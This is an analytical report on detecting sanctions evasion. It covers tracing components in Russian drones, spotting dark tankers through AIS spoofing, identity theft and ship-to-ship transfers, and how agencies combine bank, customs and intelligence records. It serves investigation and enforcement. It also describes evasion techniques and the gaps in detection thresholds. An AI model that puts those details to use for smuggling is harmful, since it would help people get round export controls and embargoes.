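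Better markings don't help if the seller never knew who the customer was. Ukrainian intelligence found eight SIM cards from the Lithuanian prepaid brand Pildyk in drones that Russia launched in 2025. The operator, Tele2 Lietuva, confirmed that the cards were bought and activated in 2024, but Lithuania did not require buyers of prepaid cards to show identification until January 2025. The operator suspects that resellers bought them in bulk but can't identify them.

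Although single traces often stop early, CAR can compare many of them. Between February 2022 and April 2025 it sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests about weapons used in Ukraine, and many of the traces, across hundreds of supply chains, led to a handful of large distributors. CAR calls these companies chokepoints and argues that they share responsibility for preventing diversion. They are sensible places to look, but the biggest distributors sell a large part of the world's chips and would appear in many traces even if they were as careful as everyone else. A small wholesaler linked to parts in two missiles is more suspicious than a large distributor linked to parts in fifty. To show that a distributor was careless, CAR would have to compare the distributor's share of the traces with its share of the market.

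CAR found that most intermediaries had no direct link to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities and were ordinary traders seeking a profit. Some do work for a state. The US Treasury alleges that Sahara Thunder, an Iranian company it designated in April 2024, was a front for Iran's defense ministry and helped finance drone sales to Russia. Many of the traced supply chains began in or passed through China or Hong Kong. A company in Hong Kong doesn't need a physical office, and its real owner can live elsewhere. CAR found no evidence that the authorities in either place knew about the sales.

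Trade data can sometimes help investigators continue after a trace stops. CAR identified KB Navis, a Russian company, as the maker of a satellite-navigation unit found in several types of missile. Commercial trade records then showed that the company's purchases from Europe stopped immediately after February 2022, while its purchases from a China-based company rose sharply. Once the wreckage had led CAR to KB Navis, it could search outward from that company, much as C4ADS did in Pakistan.

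The newest drones make the chain of purchases harder to interpret. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*, reports 76 American components among at least 98 foreign ones in a Geran-4 shot down in August. The Geran-5, a small cruise missile, had 81 among 115. Both use flight computers that contain Western chips and are made in China specifically for Alabuga, the Russian plant that assembles the drones. The last recorded buyer of an American chip may therefore be a real electronics manufacturer, with a factory and engineers who can answer a supplier's questions.

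Even a complete trace identifies the buyer long after the purchase. Investigators traced a Japanese component in a Shahed drone that Conflict Armament Research (CAR) examined in 2023 to a batch sent to a Hong Kong company in 2017. The company is now under sanctions, but it was not when it bought the parts. Investigators can start earlier if a navy intercepts a weapon on its way to the user. CAR's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* covers more than 800 missile and drone parts from seizures in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025, but these too had been bought long before.

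### A wider duty for exporters

Hayes doubts that longer control lists can stop trade in parts this common. CAR matched more than 90 percent of a sample to the Common High Priority List, but many such items come from countries that don't apply the list. Hayes proposes adding a broader end-use control to the existing ones. British end-use controls cover only unlisted goods, and only when exporters know of a forbidden use or officials have told them of one. The new control would also cover listed goods, and would apply when an exporter had reason to suspect a forbidden use. It would start with drone parts, and governments could later extend it to other goods. Hayes thinks Britain could introduce it more easily than the EU.

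Tracing could make such a rule more effective. A manufacturer that receives a trace request learns that parts it sold through a particular distributor ended up in a missile, so it could hardly claim to have no reason to suspect the distributor's next order. Without that warning, an exporter who sells a few cheap chips to an established distributor may have no reason for suspicion. Hayes also concedes that the control would not cover parts made outside the countries that adopt it.

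### What to publish

Ukraine's military intelligence agency publishes its findings in the "Foreign components in weapons" section of its War & Sanctions website. Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 100 foreign components identified in Russian drones and missiles* (2025) describes one update, which covered parts from three drones, two of them Geran-2s, and a Kh-69 missile. TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* reports that the agency had listed more than 5,000 components from over 200 weapon systems by August 2026. The Kyiv Independent gives a later total of about 6,300, and Ukrainian prosecutors say investigators have identified more than 16,000. These are counts of parts rather than purchases, and a few large orders could account for thousands of them.

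The government has privately given partner governments hundreds of serial numbers so that they and the manufacturers can trace the sales, Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine hands over hundreds of serial numbers of foreign components* reports. Prosecutors have also sent 28 requests for legal assistance to other countries, whose authorities may be able to demand records from a distributor that would ignore a letter from CAR.

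Conflict Armament Research (CAR) depends on voluntary answers and publishes less. It hides unique markings in many of its photographs, and it did not name the 26 companies whose brands were on the Kharkiv components because it was still working with industry to find out who had diverted them. Some manufacturers share sales records only if CAR agrees not to name their distributors. CAR also gives national governments 28 days to object before it adds a case to its public database, iTrace. Another reason to hide a batch number is probably that a reseller who saw it could work out which of its shipments investigators had found.

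Withholding the wholesalers' names makes CAR's conclusions hard to check. Other researchers can't repeat the trace from the European manufacturer to the three wholesalers or look the wholesalers up in trade data. CAR passes information to the EU and US governments, but a supplier relying on the published report wouldn't recognize an order from "Wholesaler B".

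## How are ships that carry sanctioned cargo detected?

Coal and crude oil fill whole ships, so a state that trades them under embargo can't hide them among other cargo. It has to hide the ship's identity, where it has been or whose cargo it carries. The officials who diverted the BBC China already knew which ship to stop, but analysts who track embargoed oil and coal usually have to find the ship first. They start with the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio signal by which ships report their identity and position.

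The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, requires the Automatic Identification System (AIS) on all passenger ships and on other ships over 300 gross tons, a measure of internal volume. Each AIS message gives the ship's identity, position, speed and course, according to *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026). The position comes from the ship's own GPS receiver, and the crew types in details such as the destination and the draft, which is how deep the hull sits in the water. AIS was designed to prevent collisions and cannot verify what a ship transmits. A captain can switch it off, feed it false coordinates or enter another ship's details.

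Each message carries a radio identity number, the MMSI, which changes when the ship changes flag. Ships in international trade also have an IMO number. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), this number stays with a ship for its whole working life.

### Gaps in the signal

A ship that switches off AIS leaves a gap in its track, but satellites can still detect it. Optical images show a ship's shape and deck layout, though not at night or through cloud. Radar works in both conditions but makes it harder to tell one type of ship from another, so investigators often need both. Bellingcat's *Grain Trail* (2023), an investigation of grain exports from occupied Sevastopol, used radar when optical images were not available.

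Software finds ships that aren't transmitting AIS signals by pairing the ships in an image with the AIS positions reported nearby. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023) describes a system that chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total distance between detected and reported positions. Analysts then examine the ships with no matching signal. Some of these may be too small to be required to use AIS, so *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) proposes estimating each ship's class and tonnage from the radar image before treating it as suspicious.

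Other satellites pick up ships' radio emissions, such as the pulses of a navigation radar, which a crew may leave on after switching off AIS. The pulses don't include the ship's name, so analysts have to match them to a ship's earlier track. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) addresses this problem.

A gap in a ship's AIS signals is weak evidence by itself. *Charting the Uncharted* (Fernández-Villaverde, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2,160 crude oil tankers a year and defined a long gap as one that exceeds 99 percent of the usual intervals between a ship's signals. In some years, the tankers the researchers considered innocent had such gaps on about as many trips as the suspicious ones. A gap is stronger evidence if it began and ended near an embargoed port and the ship had time to call there. The tanker Roma, for example, was missing from AIS for more than 40 percent of 2023. After their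 algorithm had flagged it, the researchers found a satellite image of it loading at Iran's Kharg Island on 20 August 2022 with AIS off.

Radar can also show how much port traffic AIS misses. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) compares a radar index of port activity with estimates based on AIS. At Russia's western ports, the gap between radar activity and AIS tonnage widened by 0.786 log points, a factor of about 2.2, and was largest after the December 2022 embargo on Russian oil. The AIS figure fell while the radar index did not rise. The statistical evidence is moderate (p = 0.063 for tonnage and 0.040 for port calls), and the paper doesn't estimate how much oil the missing ships carried.

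### False positions

A tanker that stops transmitting its position attracts attention from insurers and ports, and a sanctioned tanker still needs insurance and access to ports. Raymaker and colleagues think this is why some operators keep transmitting but send false coordinates. The false coordinates are meant to deceive distant observers, since a harbor pilot can see where the ship is.

Investigators can detect the crudest cases by calculating how fast a ship would have had to sail between its reported positions. Suppose a tanker reports one position and, six hours later, another 300 nautical miles away. It would have had to average 50 knots (nautical miles per hour), but large commercial ships sail well below 30. Either at least one position is false or two ships are using the same identity, and the calculation doesn't show which.

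Automated checks may miss false positions that an analyst who knows the ship would catch. Raymaker and colleagues set their speed limit at 60 knots because patrol craft can reach 45 knots, so that limit would not flag the tanker's jump. Their software also predicts each ship's next position and flags reports more than 5 kilometers away from it, but it restarts the prediction after seven minutes without a report. These settings keep false alarms rare. In 22 busy ports with no reported interference, the software flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of ships in the median port and no more than 1 percent in any port.

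Speed checks don't catch a false track that drifts slowly, so analysts need satellite images to detect it. Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit that tracks ships, found strong evidence that four tankers broadcast false positions between January and May 2023. The tankers appeared to be off Bulgaria and Romania, sometimes for weeks, while satellite images and AIS data showed them near the Kerch Strait, 400 miles away.

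### Borrowed identities

A ship can also transmit continuously under another ship's name. The Conversation's *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* describes the New Konk, which stopped using its own numbers in October 2019 and in 2020 transmitted the MMSI of another ship, the Mouson 328. The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea found a satellite image from August 2020 of the ship broadcasting as Mouson 328. The ship's shape and dimensions matched the New Konk's. The real Mouson 328 was elsewhere, registered under a new MMSI.

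IMO numbers make it harder to disguise a ship's identity, but not impossible. A draft panel report seen by NK Pro, a news service on North Korea, described major changes to the exterior of a clean ship, the Hai Zhou 168, that apparently helped it fraudulently obtain a second IMO number. The sanctioned Subblic could then use the Hai Zhou 168's original identity. Other tankers have taken the identities of demolished ships, and analysts can catch them by checking scrapping records.

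### Transfers between ships

Two ships can meet at sea and pump oil from one to the other, so the ship that brings the oil to port never visited the embargoed country. Many such transfers are legal. Ballinger (2024), in *Automatic Detection of Dark Ship-to-Ship Transfers Using Deep Learning and Satellite Imagery*, counted over 12,000 ship-to-ship transfers in the Kerch Strait from 2021 to September 2023. He found them in AIS data by looking for ships that spent at least two hours within 500 meters of each other while moving at under one knot.

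He then labeled satellite images using these ships and others with AIS on, and trained a neural network to recognize single ships and pairs transferring cargo. When the network found a pair, he searched the surrounding 500 meters for AIS signals within 12 hours of the image. If he found fewer than two ships, he counted the pair as a dark transfer, for a total of 402.

The network had an F1 score of 97 percent, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of ships it finds. The score measures how well the network recognizes ships in images, but not how many of the 402 transfers involved sanctioned cargo or how many ships went unmatched because of faulty signals. The count of 402 leaves out many transfers because Ballinger had usable images for only 55 percent of days.

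A change in a ship's draft, the depth of its hull below the waterline, can help to confirm a transfer. In one image the Russian tanker Vladimir Monomakh lay beside a larger ship that had sent no signal. About two hours later the Vladimir Monomakh's reported draft changed by 0.6 meters, which Ballinger reads as a sign that it had unloaded oil. Emptying its tanks would have changed the draft far more, so it may have passed on only part of its cargo. Crews report the draft themselves, so a smuggler can leave the reported figure unchanged.

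### Names, flags and owners

Shipowners can choose a flag by paying a fee, sometimes only a few thousand dollars (The Korea Times, 2023). Frequent changes of name, flag and owner can hide a ship's history from a customer who searches by name. The ship's IMO number links its old register entries to the new ones, unless someone has tampered with the number.

An obscure flag is suspicious, but a flag of convenience, which a ship flies only because its rules are lenient, is weak evidence of sanctions evasion because such flags are so common. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands alone accounted for 44.3 percent of the world's cargo capacity in 2022. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also distinguish dark ships, which switch off AIS to hide, from the shadow fleet, which usually means tankers that carry Russian crude outside the $60 price cap that Western governments imposed in December 2022.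 Shadow fleet tankers use non-Western insurers and services, and they may keep AIS on and break no sanctions.

### Testing the signs together

The same study scored each tanker's trips in each year for calls at embargoed ports, suspicious gaps and odd movements, and added the ship's age, flag, idle time and the size of its operator's fleet. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases without labeled examples, then used these measures to divide the tankers into "dark" and "white".

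To test the result, they collected 42 cases in which outside sources had called a particular tanker dark in a particular year. The model found 35 of them (83.3 percent). Two of the seven misses involved one ship that had no AIS data for those years. A simpler model that used only age, flag and operator found 23 (54.8 percent), so the movement data helped a good deal. The full model classifies about a quarter of the fleet as dark, and labeling the same share of ships at random would have found about ten of the cases.

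The study gives no false positive rate, because the list contained only accused ships. Any trip to a Russian port after the sanctions received the highest suspicion score, even though some buyers lawfully paid less than the cap. This scoring may have put some innocent ships in the dark group.

The researchers estimate that dark ships carried 9.3 million metric tons of crude a month from 2017 to 2023, assuming that every ship was full. They describe this both as nearly half of seaborne crude exports and as 7 percent of all crude exports recorded by the UN. Ships carry over three quarters of traded crude, so the two shares can't both be right if the totals are complete. The larger share probably reflects gaps in the UN's record of seaborne trade.

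### From a ship to the people behind it

In 2018 the UN panel reported that a tanker called the Koti had transferred cargo to a North Korean ship and had manipulated its AIS record for several days in late November. *Understanding DPRK Ship-to-Ship Transfers Using Public Records*, by the corporate data company Sayari, explains how investigators can continue from there. A Taiwanese company, Auria Resource, owned the Koti, but shortly before the transfer it had leased the tanker to Sailing Petrochemical, registered in the Marshall Islands. Investigators who checked only a register of owners would have found Auria and missed the company that the lease showed was using the ship.

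Sayari then used public records to connect the Koti to a third company, Vanguard Shipping. Sayari's *DPRK Ship-to-Ship Transfers with the Yuk Tung* counts at least three cases linked to Vanguard. None of this is a court finding, and a link through company records doesn't prove that Vanguard knew about the cargo.

Insurance files can also show who pays for a ship's cover. Twelve insurers in one international group cover 95 percent of the world's tankers, so a tanker insured elsewhere stands out. But being insured doesn't clear a ship of suspicion, because according to a panel report quoted in *North Korea Evades Sanctions With Elaborate Smuggling Strategy*, banks and insurers were unwittingly paying for and covering ships involved in illegal transfers.

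Cargo papers can help investigators detect ships that load oil legally and then dispose of it at sea. According to The Korea Times, UN reports allege that the tanker Sky Venus filled up at oil terminals, then passed its cargo to smaller vessels that supplied North Korea. Investigators can compare the terminal's loading record with the quantity the tanker delivered in its next port. If the tanker delivered much less than it loaded and no legitimate buyer received the rest, the transfer at sea is hard to explain as a legitimate sale.

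Oil deliveries are easier to count than to measure by volume. Newstalk ZB reported on US documents that listed 89 likely deliveries of refined oil by North Korean tankers in five months. If the tankers were one-third full, they had already exceeded the UN's yearly limit of 500,000 barrels. If they were about 90 percent full, they had delivered nearly 1.4 million barrels. Satellite images of the port could support the count, but the volume depended on an assumption about how full the tankers were.

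### After the panel

Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which ended on 30 April 2024. That October, 11 countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Members include the United States, Japan, South Korea and Britain. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes it as a voluntary group. It has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it, so both can dismiss its findings more easily than those of the panel, which included their nationals.

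The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. According to Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, the team found that four Russian-flagged cargo vessels had made at least 64 voyages between the North Korean port of Rajin and two Russian ports since September 2023. The team estimated that North Korea had sent Russia 4.2 to 5.8 million munitions by March 2025. It also reported refined oil deliveries to North Korea far above the UN limit. The second report, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Korean IT workers abroad rather than ships, according to the UK government.

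### Hormuz and the Black Sea in 2026

Electronic warfare during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, has made innocent ships look like smugglers. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reported false ship tracks that ran in straight lines across open water and even land. Coastal states, possibly including the UAE and Qatar as well as Iran, caused the interference. In June, jamming affected an average of 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz, according to UA.News' *Captains urged to navigate without GPS amid Iran-linked jamming* (2026).

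Raymaker and colleagues distinguish ships affected by outside interference from ships that falsify their own positions. Interference moves the reported positions of many ships at once, usually in a similar pattern, while a ship that falsifies its own position does so alone. In data from late 2024 and early 2025, they found 31 zones where many ships reported impossible movements, including one at Hormuz more than a year before the war. The tanker Hyperion reported false inland positions near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route did not. They estimate that between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships were probably falsifying their positions. The lower figure counts only ships with half an hour of mostly impossible reports, while the upper figure counts ships with any impossible report. The method is weakest in the zones that matter most, such as Hormuz, because a smuggler there can look like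 another ship affected by interference.

Tankers carrying legal cargo also switch off AIS around the Strait of Hormuz, because Iran has been attacking merchant ships and crews want to avoid becoming targets. *Ships go 'dark' in Hormuz as IRGC spurs high-stakes hide-and-seek at sea* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that some crews also reduce their radio and radar use, which makes it harder for satellites to find the ships by their emissions. MarineLink's *Gulf Oil Producers Build Tanker Fleet as Security Risks Mount Around Hormuz* describes nearly 230 tankers tied to Gulf national oil companies, many with AIS off for safety. They carry crude to waters off the UAE and Oman and pump it into other tankers. On a tracking map, these voyages look much like the smuggling of Iranian oil. *Dark Transits in Hormuz* (Sharma, 2026) argues that what matters is whether an owner can later prove that AIS was off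 for security reasons.

In late November, a ship that probably didn't exist appeared on AIS, the ship-tracking system, as the Khat Shekan, a huge Iranian tanker bound for China. Its signals indicated that it had passed American forces, apparently breaking the US blockade of Iran. gCaptain reported that the ship had no IMO number and no record of earlier voyages. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that satellite images showed no ship making those movements.

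Raymaker and colleagues found similar interference in the Black Sea, affecting between 902 and 2,297 ships, mainly around Sevastopol, Sochi and Novorossiysk. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) reports signs of it near Murmansk and in the Baltic, which are also on Russian export routes. If interference moves an honest ship's reported position by more than 500 meters, Ballinger's method would count the ship as silent. Some of his 402 dark transfers could be errors of this kind, although his images predate the data on interference.

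### What a listing changes

Designation affects a ship when ports, banks and insurers respect it, but the owner can respond by hiding the ship better. The Billions No. 18 was designated on 28 December 2017 over an oil transfer to a North Korean tanker. According to Windward, a ship-tracking company that supplied the UN panel, the ship's AIS signal disappeared a month later, and it then adopted a false identity.

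Most of the ships that investigators find are not on a sanctions list. Lloyd's List's *UN calls for more robust monitoring of subterfuge shipping* counted 57 vessels in one panel report, only 14 of them under sanctions. A shipping agent who checked names against the lists would have cleared the other 43.

Foreign port calls by sanctioned ships linked to North Korea rose from 4 in 2019 to 25 in 2025, although the fleet grew little, according to Lloyd's List's *North Korea's sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark*. Suspected ship-to-ship transfers reached 91 in 2025, the most in 11 years. The researchers who compiled these figures attribute the increases to the end of UN monitoring. Still, 25 recorded calls is very few for a whole fleet, so listing ships probably does close many ports to them, at least when they use their own names. Governments seldom detain ships. In July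 2026 South Korea confirmed that it was holding a small cargo vessel, its first such detention in more than two years, according to The Maritime Executive's *South Korea Confirms Detaining Vessel Smuggling for North Korea* (2026).

The trade continues. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026), a lawmaker told reporters that South Korea's intelligence service estimates North Korea exported 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025 and imported more than seven times its permitted amount of refined oil.

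A naval blockade has done more than sanctions to stop Iran's oil exports. Iranian oil kept moving through years of sanctions and the first months of the war, but gCaptain reports that the blockade reimposed in July cut off a vital source of income. The data firm Kpler projects that Iran's oil export revenue will fall to zero by mid-December, according to FleetLeaks. On 18 November the United States extended the blockade to transfers of Iranian cargo at sea. US officers now have to distinguish these from Gulf producers' transfers in the same region, which are often made with AIS off.

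## How do agencies combine what banks, customs and intelligence services each see?

An officer who has to tell Iranian oil from a Gulf producer's oil needs the ship's track and also records of who sold the cargo and who paid for it, which other agencies hold. Investigators of smuggled equipment also depend on other agencies' records. The vacuum pump order from the beginning, with a few more invented details, shows how three records that each look harmless can together expose a network.

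### Three records of one pump

On 3 March the printer importer in the trading hub pays the broker $46,000. A week later the broker pays the American manufacturer $40,000. Both dollar payments pass through a US correspondent bank, which handles payments for foreign banks. A compliance clerk there asks the foreign bank why a dealer in office equipment is paying an industrial broker, gets no answer and files a report. The report lists names, dates and sums but doesn't mention a pump. The payment may be innocent, since dealers sometimes move into new lines of business.

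The customs declaration follows on 2 April. Between them, the declaration and the license it cites name the manufacturer, the broker, the glass-coating plant and the warehouse that will receive one pump worth $40,000. The two documents are consistent, and neither mentions the printer importer.

The third record is an intercepted message in which an official at the embargoed country's procurement office asks the importer's manager when "the item" will arrive. The office also buys printers, so "the item" may be a printer.

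An analyst who has all three records starts with the message because only it mentions a forbidden buyer. She searches the bank reports for the importer and finds its payment to the broker. She then searches the customs records for the broker and finds the pump, listed at the same amount the broker paid out a week after receiving the importer's money. The remaining $6,000 looks like his commission. She could still be wrong, because the broker may have bought the pump for the glass plant and done some other job for the importer. An official therefore visits the plant and finds that its engineers have never heard of the pump.

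The importer's other payments lead the analyst to two more brokers, whose names appear on declarations for a furnace and a shipment of valves. She now has three suppliers who didn't know about each other. But if the importer had paid in another currency through banks outside the United States, there might have been no report to find. A misspelled name on the declaration could also have made the search fail.

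### What banks report

US banks must file a suspicious-activity report under the Bank Secrecy Act when they suspect that a transaction involves a crime. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Financial institutions file several million a year, on everything from check fraud to terrorism, so analysts need a way to pick out the ones related to exports.

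In June 2022 FinCEN and BIS issued a joint alert that described signs of Russian export-control evasion and asked banks to put the key term "FIN-2022-RUSSIABIS" in their reports. Banks enter the term in one field of the form and describe the link to export evasion in the narrative, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN and BIS Issue Joint Alert*. Analysts can then search for the term. The agencies issued a second alert in May 2023 and announced another key term that November, for evasion of US export controls worldwide. Matthew Axelrod, who then ran export enforcement at BIS, believed FinCEN had never issued a joint alert with another agency before the June 2022 one, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Navigating the Convergence of Sanctions Evasion, Export Control Evasion, and Money Laundering* (2025).

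FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* covers the 333 reports that mentioned the alerts by 12 July 2023. Banks filed 96 percent of the reports. In total, the 333 reports describe almost $1 billion in suspicious activity. That total includes payments that never went through and reports that update earlier ones, so it doesn't measure the value of smuggled goods.

A change of payer was one sign of evasion. A US company that makes parts for fluid transfer systems received wires from Russia until October 2022, when a company in Central Asia began paying it instead. Central Asian companies, often subsidiaries of Russian ones, also bought from suppliers that had previously dealt with related Russian companies. In another report, a UAE electronics retailer was dealing with companies in unrelated businesses from Estonia to Kyrgyzstan, and the bank couldn't work out why. FinCEN describes these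 cases as potential evasion because any of them could be legitimate. For example, a Russian group might lawfully supply its Kazakh factory.

According to the Institute for Financial Integrity's summary of a June 2025 FinCEN advisory, Iran buys drone components from China with money from smuggled oil and other illicit business. Exchange houses in third countries convert foreign currency into dollars, using correspondent accounts to reach the US financial system, and deliver the dollars to officials or proxies outside Iran. Payments in an exchange house's name are harder to trace because investigators may not be able to tell which client it is acting for. But the correspondent accounts could also connect a tanker's cargo to a purchase of drone parts, which ship and component investigators would otherwise treat as separate cases.

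### The banks' objection

Banks object that they rarely see the goods and usually see shipping papers only if they finance the sale. FinCEN found that most of the 333 reports did not specify the item, and that banks had worked out the customer's industry from their own files or public sources.

BIS accepts much of this objection in its October 2024 guidance to banks. According to Crowell & Moring's *New BIS Guidance Continues Trend of Enhanced EAR Compliance Expectations* (2024), BIS does not expect banks to look for red flags while a payment is going through, but it recommends that they compare the names on cross-border payments with some of its lists before releasing the money. Banks should also check their customers against a wider set of lists and look for red flags after the payment.

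BIS applies the same knowledge standard to banks as to exporters, so a bank that can't explain a red flag should stop handling payments between the same parties. The standard covers foreign banks too if the goods are under US jurisdiction. BIS may also respond to a suspicious-activity report by giving the bank information about the customer. Like BIS's letters to suppliers, this makes it harder for the recipient to claim later that it didn't know.

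The law firm points out that banks may struggle to identify which payments need this screening. The guidance can also make investigators' work harder, because a cautious bank may drop the printer importer after the first odd payment, and the importer can then move to a bank that files fewer reports. US investigators can ask a bank in writing to keep a suspicious account open, but only if they already know about the account.

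### The centers and task forces

In the United States, the main body for combining these records is the Export Enforcement Coordination Center, which President Barack Obama created in 2010 by Executive Order 13558. It replaced a voluntary network and coordinates agencies that can seize goods or investigate exporters. Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), runs the center, according to ICE's *Export Enforcement Coordination Center*. The center's most concrete product is a deconfliction protocol, which agencies use to find out whether another agency is already investigating the same target.

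The center was also supposed to have an "Intel Cell" through which intelligence services and investigators would share information. *Export Controls* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, recommended procedures for this sharing. In 2019 GAO reported that the cell had a written plan but no staff. The Department of Homeland Security said it would take no further action, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. The center still seems to exist. A federal data catalog entry, *Export Enforcement Coordination Center*, updated in September 2025, calls it the government's primary forum for export enforcement, but this is weak evidence of how active the center is, and the entry does not show whether the cell was ever staffed.

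The Disruptive Technology Strike Force has prosecutors, which the center lacks. It launched on 16 February 2023 with BIS, the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 US Attorneys' Offices in 12 metropolitan regions, according to the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* (2023). Ambrose's *New DOJ Technology Protection Team Makes First Charges* (2023) reports that the strike force announced its first five cases three months later. Two involved exports to Russia and one involved Iranian weapons programs. The other two involved theft of trade secrets for China's benefit, which is a different crime from covert purchasing. The strike force held a summit in February 2024. The Justice Department has since archived its account of the meeting, and it is unclear whether the strike force still works as a separate unit in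 late 2026.

Staff numbers are clearer for BIS, which co-led the strike force. Its enforcement arm had grown by 76 positions to 247, and it had asked Congress for almost 200 more special agents, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). BIS reports a "major ramp-up" in enforcement personnel in 2026, but Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes significant staff turnover over the same period, and new agents need time to learn the work.

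The United States also shares enforcement information in three international groups: one with the G7, one with Japan and South Korea, and one, called the E5, with other English-speaking allies. Britain splits enforcement among several domestic agencies. The Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation has enforced financial sanctions since 2016. The Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation opened in October 2024 and can fine companies for some trade breaches without a criminal trial. Banks and law firms must report suspected breaches to it. Customs officers still enforce the rules on goods that cross the British border, so different agencies could handle a pump and the payment for it.

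The IAEA does similar analysis with much weaker powers, since it can't seize goods or force companies to answer questions. After Khan's network came to light in 2004, it set up a unit to study covert nuclear trade, which relies partly on information that companies and governments volunteer. Suppliers can tell it about inquiries they refused, which don't appear in customs records. Analysts can compare what a country's buyers are looking for with what the country has declared and what inspectors have found. If several suppliers report inquiries for centrifuge-grade steel from a country that has declared no enrichment, inspectors have a reason to ask questions. Most of the agency's results are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how often this work has revealed undeclared activity.

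### Secrecy, privacy and rivalry

In the pump case, one analyst could read all three records, but analysts often can't. The 2012 GAO audit found that several US field offices had few investigators with high-level clearances and little secure equipment for receiving classified information. Fourteen years later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that some new BIS specialists lacked the clearance to search certain export systems. They worked from spreadsheets prepared by senior colleagues, so they could search only the data those colleagues had included.

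Licensing officials have a similar problem. Commerce's BIS handles applications on an unclassified system, while the Defense, Energy and State departments review them on a classified one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says* describes GAO's finding that reviewers did not have easy access to all the relevant information about the buyers. GAO recommended that Commerce fix this. Commerce agreed, but said in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further.

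The law also limits what agencies and companies can share. A US bank may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported it. This rule keeps suspects from learning of an investigation, but it also stops the correspondent bank from warning the pump manufacturer. Another US law protects banks from lawsuits when they share suspicions with one another, but doesn't require them to share. Bank secrecy or data protection law in the trading hub may prevent the importer's bank from sending its files abroad.

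Agencies also compete for cases. In 2006 GAO found that they had trouble agreeing on how to proceed, and that cooperation often depended on whether individual investigators got along. The agencies did not systematically tell the State and Commerce departments how criminal cases had ended, though both departments could refuse licenses to people with convictions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2010) describes earlier disputes over which agency had authority, caused by poor coordination. The deconfliction protocol addresses part of this, but agencies that know they have the same target can still disagree about what to do next.

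### Charging a network or watching it

Agencies disagree most when one wants to arrest a broker and another wants to keep reading his mail. The British and American officials who let Khan's network keep operating faced this choice. In the pump case, seizing the crate would stop one delivery but might lead the procurement office to abandon the importer. Prosecutors would also have to explain in court how they knew about the pump, so the intelligence service might prefer no trial.

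Prosecutors can subpoena bank records and show them to a jury without revealing the intercept that led them to the account. Some recent convictions were for the payments rather than the export. According to BIS, Stanislav Romanyuk was sentenced to 33 months for an international money laundering conspiracy involving a jig grinder, a precision machine tool, bound for Russia. Feliks Medvedev received 46 months for running an unlicensed money-transmitting business that moved millions of dollars through the United States for Russian enterprises.

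Investigations are slow even when everyone agrees to prosecute. BIS generally needs four to five years to investigate and close a case. It opened 290 cases about exports to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and only seven had closed when the inspector general examined them. According to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*, the head of BIS enforcement told Congress that he supports a longer statute of limitations. Meanwhile, agents can detain suspicious shipments, as BIS did 705 times in fiscal year 2025.

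### Has coordination found more networks?

FinCEN makes the strongest claim for combining records, writing that bank reports combined with BIS data have "directly enabled export enforcement actions", including seizures and additions to the Entity List. This is plausible and similar to the pump case. But FinCEN is describing its own program, and it doesn't say how many of the 333 reports led to an action, how many concerned innocent companies or how many cases BIS would have found anyway.

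Case totals are not a substitute, because they can rise for unrelated reasons. BIS counts 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, but the increase could come from more agents or different priorities. The totals also include much besides covert procurement. The convictions BIS lists for fiscal year 2025 include a heroin and fentanyl conspiracy, gun smuggling to Mexico and false papers for stolen vehicles.

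Auditors have mostly found that the agencies have no better measures. In 2012 GAO asked the center to measure how much illicit transshipment agencies were detecting and to track it over time. This was part of the recommendation that GAO closed in 2019. GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) reports that agencies still had no measurable targets and could not fully assess their progress. The agencies judged that export controls had hindered Russia's purchases of US military technology but had not stopped them.

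Coordination has sped up license determinations, the official rulings on whether an item needed an export license. Investigators often need one before they can prove an export violation. GAO found in 2012 that these rulings were often late. BIS moved the requests to an electronic system in 2014, and requests from Homeland Security then took about 13 to 15 days on average. Faster rulings help after an officer has stopped a shipment, but they don't help officers decide which shipments to stop.

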